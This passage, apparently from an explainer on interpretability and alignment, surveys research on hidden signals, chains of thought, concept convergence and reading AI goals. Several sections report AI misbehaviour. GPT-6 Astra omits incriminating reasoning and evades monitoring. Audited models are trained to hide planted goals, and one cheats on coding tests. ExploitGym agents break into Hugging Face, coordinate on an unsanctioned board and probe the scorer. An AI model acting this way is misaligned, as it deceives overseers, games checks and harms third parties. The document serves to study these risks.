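Even the lowest shares are well above chance, so the effect does not require shared starting weights, although they make it much stronger in the Pythia models. In the OLMo models, transfer was slightly weaker between networks that shared only starting weights than between networks that shared only training data, which does not follow from the gradient argument. Training on similar text may give two networks some of the same accidental links between numbers and animals.

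Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, which contradicts the claim that the effect needs LoRA. Their strongest results for transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training had made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so these figures may not apply to normal use.

Students can also learn from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for copies of the same model. The probabilities include those for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. When students learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the transfer. Much of what passes between models in this case is ordinary information about animals.

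### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether a teacher model passes a preference to a student through links they call semantic. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the transfer if semantic links carry the preference, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that this does not prove that accidental links are the only carrier.

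Different models seem to acquire the preference from different properties of the number lists. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number first. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students only 5% to 36%. In earlier studies of larger models, shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect, so the numbers' order or context must matter in those models.

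A model can acquire the preference even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's answer about its favourite animal, then left out numbers that pushed it away from a target such as the elephant. This was enough to change the answer. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds, so any link between a number and elephants is an accident of the particular network. The note is preliminary, and Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works.

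In most of these experiments, the numbers are a statistical trace with no meaning of their own. Nothing about owls makes one list of numbers more suitable than another, although the preference the numbers produce is easy to understand. But networks with different starting weights could learn from the mislabelled images to classify real photographs, so the hidden signal in those images had some connection to what cats and birds look like.

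### Odd wording in written reasoning

Before answering, many language models write out their reasoning in text called a chain of thought. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer without rewarding clear wording in the chain of thought. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported odd and compressed wording in the chains of thought of OpenAI's model o3. The model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" where their usual meanings did not fit.

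The wording could be a habit that training never removed, a shorthand for a familiar idea, or a label for an idea that people lack. Editing the text would help to tell these apart. If deleting the odd words does not change the model's answers, the words are probably filler. If deleting them makes the answers worse but a plain English phrase works equally well in their place, they are a code for a human concept. A non-human concept is worth considering only if no such phrase works, and even then the model might just be reacting to unfamiliar text. Strange wording alone does not show that a concept is non-human, since Duan and colleagues' strings look far stranger and still convey ordinary arithmetic problems.

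### GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought

A chain of thought can also become less informative while remaining readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor for signs of misbehavior than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

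OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI says its findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

These results concern what the text leaves out, so they are not evidence that Astra uses unfamiliar concepts. Plain English can omit or misdescribe a step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition did. Reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text would be a much clearer case of a non-human code, but OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of that in Astra.

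Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. Unwritten steps can still involve ordinary concepts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the concept "spider" without writing it when it worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has.

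## Whether different networks converge on the same concepts

The strange features of image classifiers and Go programs could disappear as networks get better at prediction. If the structure of the world makes certain concepts especially useful, any learner that predicts the world well enough should end up with roughly those concepts, whatever its design. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed one version of this idea in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). The paper that proposed a later version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, measures how similar different networks' representations are.

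### Concepts that the world might favour

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for most systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information relevant far away from the system, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. For example, a litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer who wants to predict its effect on a larger machine usually needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth thinks that human concepts are summaries of this kind.

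Wentworth allows that some minds lack concepts that others have. In the discussion under his post, he gives the example of a tribe near the equator that never needs a concept of snow. He claims that no two natural concepts are arbitrarily close to each other, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will mean the same thing by it. He points out that people can learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if it had a vast number of possible meanings.

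One commenter replied that concepts can be useful without being unique. People have nearly identical brains, yet different cultures and academic fields divide up the same subject differently. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island, which sometimes doesn't exist, was a refuge for emergencies. The navigators also found Western maps very hard to understand.

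Even if Wentworth is right, a network could have natural concepts that people lack. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and people today may lack other concepts that a more capable learner would find. Only machines would have such a concept until a person learned it.

The natural abstraction hypothesis has had little direct testing. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, noted that there had been no major experiments almost two years after he announced the project. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it.

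### Measuring whether two networks agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows because both are partial records of the same world.

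Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, because a neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. If *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for input *x*, the similarity of two inputs is *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ⱼ). For each input *i*, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and calculate

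score for *i* = (number of neighbours on both lists) / *k*.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much two networks agree about which inputs are similar. Each network gives a list of the *k* inputs nearest to a given input, and the score for that input is the fraction of the entries that the two lists share. The overall score is the average over all inputs, which is 1 if the lists always match. One comparison of an image network with a language model used photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. Suppose the three photographs nearest to a picture of a harbour show a beach, a ship and a lake, while the three captions nearest to the harbour's caption describe the same ship, a bridge and a fish market. Only the ship is in both lists, so with *k* = 3 the score for the harbour is 1/3.

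Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image networks. But the highest score between the two kinds of network was only about 0.16 with *k* = 10, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement plus some noise, or poor agreement.

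They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions over complicated ones. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best solution to that task satisfies

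*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log[*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + constant,

where *P*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs and *P*(*a* | *b*) is how often it occurs near *b*. If gulls appear in 2% of all scenes and in 10% of scenes near a boat, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. If every event produced exactly one picture and one caption, this ratio would be the same for pictures as for captions, so both networks would learn the same similarities.

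Real pictures and captions don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse, and that a photograph can hardly express a belief in free speech. They expect networks to agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures make larger networks look more alike than they are. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all inputs at once. With *n* inputs and *d* activations per input, the CKA score of two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, so wider networks get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks also get higher scores by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every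 layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher when there are more pairs of layers to compare.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the score each time. They took as a threshold *τ* the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, then rescaled the real score *s*:

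calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*.

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29. When the researchers reported the best match across layers, they also searched the shuffled data for its best match.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

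### Larger datasets

The nearest-neighbour result came from only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this is too few to detect fine distinctions. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles, so both networks pick them. In a collection of millions, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car.

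With ten neighbours, the score for one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it when there are millions to choose from. That is correct, and Koepke and colleagues also treat the larger collection as a finer test. But pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still agreed strongly in the larger collections, so networks can agree on close neighbours when they receive the same kind of input. The original score therefore showed that image networks and language models agree about broad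 groups, and the larger collections show that this agreement doesn't extend to close neighbours.

Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues correlated the networks' distances between pairs of inputs. Agreement between image networks and language models was only 51% to 58% as high as agreement between two image networks. Within single classes, such as one breed of dog, it was 77% to 85% as high. This does not fit well with their summary that the networks share broad categories and mostly differ in the details, since the overall arrangement of the classes and their members matched less well than the arrangement inside a class.

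The tendency of more capable language models to agree more with image networks is also less clear than it was in 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. The newer models partly continued the trend when ability was measured by text prediction or everyday common sense, but their agreement with image networks levelled off when ability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge.

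Scores also depend on what researchers show the networks. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which agreement varied with how much information two kinds of input shared. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that the choice of pictures can raise or lower the agreement between image networks and language models. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have no consensus on what the networks are converging to, if they are converging at all.

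### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with people

These experiments compare networks with other networks. Wentworth's hypothesis also requires networks to use the same concepts as people, and networks could share a concept that no person has.

Some evidence connects the two kinds of agreement. Earlier researchers found that language models trained only on text place colours at distances that resemble the differences people perceive between them. Huh and colleagues reproduced this, and obtained roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. The language models could have learned the arrangement from people's descriptions of colour, but the photograph counts didn't rely on descriptions. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence* notes that Hosseini and colleagues also linked agreement between networks to how well the networks predict brain activity.

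But networks can also converge on something non-human. Adversarial examples made for one image classifier can fool others, and the ring attack that beats one Go program can also beat others. Better networks don't always match people more closely. Training on eight broad classes produced similarity judgements more human-like than those of several much larger networks.

Shared habits among AI developers are another possible cause of convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Many networks also learn from overlapping collections of internet text and images. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not show that networks represent the same reality, because they might all have learned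 the same misleading correlation. For example, networks meant to recognize cows could have similar structure because they all learned to detect grass instead.

### Olah's conjecture about readability

If capable networks converge on human concepts, they should become easier for people to understand as they improve. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, conjectured that this would happen only for a while. Hubinger stresses that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

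In this account, very simple models, such as a linear regression with its list of weights, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. Even stronger models can represent those concepts properly and become readable again. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. He expected readability to keep improving until models reached about human-level performance, and then to fall again as they moved to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

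The final fall in interpretability need not contradict the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the later concepts could be natural ones that people haven't discovered. But it would mean that the resemblance to human concepts is temporary. Hubinger thinks the fall depends on who is interpreting the model, since an overseer with help from AI systems might still understand concepts that an unaided person could not.

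### A test with 377 people

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) compared how well people understand the features of six vision transformers. Two learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

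A 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks and found that more capable ones were not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues suspected that people could answer by elimination, so they repeated the task for two of the networks, replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones that carried almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for this reversed the two networks' interpretability ranking.

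Colin and colleagues extracted features from each network's last layer with sparse autoencoders. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction of the label. For each feature, people saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it.

In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. If *p* is the share of the picture with lower activation than the clicked point, and *m* is the same share for a point of average activation, the score for a click above the average is

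0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.91, the score is 0.85. A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. In the other task, people described the feature in words. One separate network measured how well each description fitted the pictures (plausibility), and another measured how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the study's attention and practice checks. The table gives the location scores as percentages.

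| Network | Location (chance 50) | Plausibility (chance 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images, on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, although it scored lowest on location and agreement. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to their actual understanding.

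None of the three measures had a statistically significant correlation with performance on image classification, segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture) or grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six networks are too few to establish that. The correlation between segmentation performance and plausibility was −0.77, which would be a strong negative relationship if it held in a larger sample.

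Features active in a small part of the image were easier to interpret, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. Networks that matched people's broad similarity judgements also had features that were easier to interpret, with correlations of about 0.85 on the THINGS data, but matching people's fine distinctions had no significant correlation. The result for broad similarity is weaker evidence because it is based on six networks and was one of many tests, with p-values of 0.03 to 0.036.

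Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform well partly because they develop "superhuman" features that are useful but make little sense to people. That would resemble the final drop in Olah's curve. However, a feature spread across a whole picture may be hard to locate even if it represents something ordinary, such as dim light or an indoor scene. The comparison may also favour networks trained on labels, because the researchers selected features by their importance for predicting ImageNet's human-named categories.

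The results are evidence against the simple claim that, in the middle part of the curve, any stronger network is easier to read. They don't rule out that readability rises with strength among networks with the same kind of training. ViT-B scored higher than the smaller ViT-S on location and agreement, and DINOv3 scored higher than DINOv2 on every measure of understanding, although DINOv3's training also encouraged features that respond to small regions. To find out whether readability rises and then falls, researchers would need to train one design on the same data at many sizes and test how well people understand each version.

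## What this implies for reading and predicting an AI's goals

Even if people could inspect every number inside an advanced AI system, they might not be able to tell what it is trying to achieve. One argument for this starts from non-human concepts:

1. Neural networks form some concepts that people lack.
2. A network's goals may be framed in those concepts.
3. People can recognise a goal inside a network only if they can name the concepts in it.
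4. Therefore, people may be unable to read a network's goals.

AlphaZero's chess plans give the first premise some support, though only for concepts that top players could partly learn. The larger dispute is whether an AI's goals would involve such concepts and, if so, whether people could learn to recognise them.

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a bold version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would very likely not translate into comprehensible human thinking, even if someone could see past the raw numbers.

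Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support this. Researchers have since found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary words such as "spider", and changed the model's answers by swapping them. His claim is too strong for at least part of what language models compute, although researchers have not named most of their activity.

Yudkowsky expects training to produce a mismatch between what developers reward and what an AI pursues. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception. His argument doesn't depend on the AI having strange concepts. He also points out that training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goal can behave perfectly throughout training. On this view, advanced AI systems would agree with people about many facts and still pursue different goals. They might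 also store those facts in unfamiliar terms, much as two maps can describe the same island using different coordinates.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the related problem of training a model to honestly report knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. In the paper's example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may represent the tampering, because its predictions depend on what happens to the cameras, but the footage it predicts looks fine.

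Their main example, which *Core assumptions of ELK* quotes, is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI controls to protect a diamond. The AI's plans can be so complicated that people can't tell whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe, for example because a fake has replaced it.

An obvious approach is to train a second network, called a reporter, to read the prediction model's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People provide the training answers for cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers, one that translates what the prediction model represents and one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe.

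| What happens | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

People can correctly label the visible theft and the undisturbed vault, and both reporters get those right. The reporters differ only on the faked footage, which people would label wrongly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a language model. If the training answers contain no mistakes, training doesn't favour telling the truth over telling people what they already think is true. If the answers contain people's mistakes, training favours the latter.

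*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Suppose the AI's prediction model tracks atoms and has no representation of a diamond. A reporter that translates the model's predictions for people must then work out which arrangements of atoms they would describe as "the diamond is in the vault". Most arrangements have a right answer, but some do not, such as when a thief has replaced half of the diamond's atoms with identical ones.

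For Christiano and colleagues, such a mismatch only has to be possible, because the Alignment Research Center wants methods that work in the worst case. Their problem can also arise without unfamiliar concepts, since every entry in the table uses ordinary ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku acted somewhat like the imitating reporter when it explained its addition by describing the method taught in schools. A solution would make unreadable goals less dangerous, because people could ask what a plan would really lead to before letting an AI carry it out.

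### Replies from optimists

Paul Christiano is much less sure than Yudkowsky that AI systems will be alien. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI systems may learn much about how to think by predicting people, even if words capture only the surface of human thought. They may also gain much of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and experiments that people would recognise as science. This reply applies best to language models, but AlphaZero also developed many human concepts without training on any human games.

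If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people could specify a goal using concepts that an AI also uses, and look for those concepts inside the AI. However, sharing those concepts would not make the AI adopt the goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can shape an AI's values without being able to read them. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly, which no parent or teacher can do to a child's brain. They also argue that human values must be fairly simple, because small children learn them, and that language models train on text with many examples of moral judgement. If they are right, being unable to read an AI's goals matters less. But developers would still need evidence that training had produced the intended goal, and good behaviour in training is weak evidence when several goals would produce the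 same behaviour.

### What AlphaZero's goal predicts

An AI can use unfamiliar concepts without having a strange goal. Some of AlphaZero's concepts are unfamiliar, but its goal, winning at chess, is known and simple.

Knowing an AI's goal also lets people make some predictions without understanding its concepts. Someone who can't guess AlphaZero's next move can still predict that it will beat a grandmaster. Knowing the goal can also explain a puzzling choice, such as AlphaZero forcing a draw where a grandmaster would have set traps.

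Such predictions depend on the program being good at reaching its goal in the situation at hand. KataGo also aims to win, but it usually lost to the ring attacker. To predict a system's behaviour, we need to know its abilities and blind spots as well as its goal.

AlphaZero is also an unusually easy case, because people wrote its reward and search and so knew its goal without having to find it in the activations. The example weakens the inference from unfamiliar concepts to unfamiliar goals, but it can't show that people could find a goal in a network's activations if they hadn't specified it.

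### Agents that learned the wrong target

A network can earn high rewards in training while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was the wrong one.

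An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done better only because it avoided monsters and lava more often.

Langosco and colleagues also describe how to infer a goal from behaviour. Let *R* be a possible goal, expressed as a reward function, and *τ* (tau) the path an agent takes. Then

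*P*(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *P*(*τ* | *R*) · *P*(*R*),

where *P*(*R*) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand, and *P*(*τ* | *R*) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take that path.

Suppose three goals seem equally plausible: reaching the coin, going right, and reaching the wall at the end. All three lead to the same path on the training levels, so watching the agent there can't show which goal it has. Now the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level. If that path has a probability of 0.1 for an agent whose goal is the coin and 0.8 for an agent with either of the other goals, the probability that the goal is the coin falls from a third to about 6%, and the other two rise to about 47% each. Telling those two apart takes another test. In further experiments, Langosco and colleagues found more support for "move right" than for "move to the wall".

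The formula can rank only goals that someone has listed. If the agent's real goal used a concept nobody had thought of, the formula would favour whichever listed goal produced the most similar behaviour. This supports the premise that people can recognise only what they can name, at least for this way of inferring goals.

The learned goals in the study's other games were also easy to describe. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but it learned to collect keys because keys were scarce in training. Given twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues built these games with a plausible wrong goal in mind, so the results don't measure how often a network would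 learn a goal without a familiar name.

A network may not have a single goal to read. In the CoinRun network, the part that chooses moves had learned to go right, while the part that forecasts reward had learned to associate reward with a particular location.

More varied training fixed much of the problem without anyone examining the network's internals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which wrong goal to rule out.

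### Finding a target inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked for a goal in a network's activations as well as its behaviour. The network had learned to steer a mouse through a maze to cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. The researchers found eleven activation channels that tracked the cheese's location.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This could only partly redirect the mouse towards the other location. When the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right corner, where the cheese had been during training. The network seems to have had at least two targets, the cheese and the corner, and which one it pursued depended on the maze.

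Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found evidence of plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its designers had not built in any planning. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These predictions formed a plan that the network improved before acting. When the researchers altered the activations along the probes' vectors to represent a different route, the network often followed that route.

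These two studies are good evidence that people can find and change a target or plan inside a small network, because both tested their findings by intervening on the activations. They weaken the claim that goals are unreadable in principle. But the researchers knew the games and started with the right concepts, such as cheese and the direction of a push. Bush and colleagues also found how the network planned to solve the puzzle, which is different from discovering that solving it was the network's goal.

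### Audits of planted objectives

Language models are harder to test because nobody knows their true goals, so nobody can check an auditor's answer. Researchers get around this by planting a goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that grade answers during training, even when those scores rested on known grading mistakes. They also trained it to hide this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

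Three of the teams succeeded, using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes much of their success to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without access to them failed. That team also couldn't inspect the model's weights, so its failure alone doesn't show which kind of access mattered more. The training data included written descriptions of the mistakes that the model exploited. Auditors would not have that help with a goal that nobody had described.

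Human audits are slow, and people who already know the answer can't repeat one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator to audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or opposition to AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess.

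The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, used one extra tool in most tests, and then listed ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The table gives average success rates for some of the tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and many automatically written passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
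| Conversation and many automatically prompted imitations of a user | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Conversation and activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Across all the models, however, these tools did worse than the three best text-only tools. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

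The investigator often failed even when it had relevant evidence. Forming the right suspicion was much harder than checking one. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

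People can describe every behaviour in the benchmark in a sentence, yet the investigator missed most of them when it could only talk to the model. A goal can therefore be hard to find even when human concepts are enough to describe it. But the success of text-only tools shows that an auditor can sometimes infer what a model is disposed to do without finding it in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues used only one investigator and say they could have made better use of the tools, so a stronger investigator might do better.

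People planted all of these goals and behaviours and defined them in human terms, so the audits can't test whether a network's own goals might involve unfamiliar concepts. The scoring couldn't detect such a goal either, because a guess had to match an English description. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, since narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery or growing more cheerful during a conversation, are closer to habits than to goals.

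### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied misbehaviour that arose as a side effect of training. Training a language model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training, and found features that had become more active. The most important one also responded to passages in which morally dubious characters speak, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in a model trained on the wrong answers.

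This is better evidence of what training produces by itself than the audits are, because the developers had not written the broader behaviour into the training data. It counts against the premise that goals will involve non-human concepts, at least for language models, since the model seems to have reused a kind of character from human writing. But the label "toxic persona", like other feature labels, may leave out part of what the feature represents. A persona is also a way of behaving that could go with many different goals.

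### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions.

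METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached the somewhat different conclusion that the agents seemed to be primarily motivated by learning how the automatic scorer worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought.

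The agents had a reason to care about the scorer. METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. OpenAI's set-up included no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags.

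METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Each attacker could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
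| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons, so the original account was not entirely wrong. METR identified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%, but says the two were often hard to tell apart. Many attackers had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and were just looking for anything useful.

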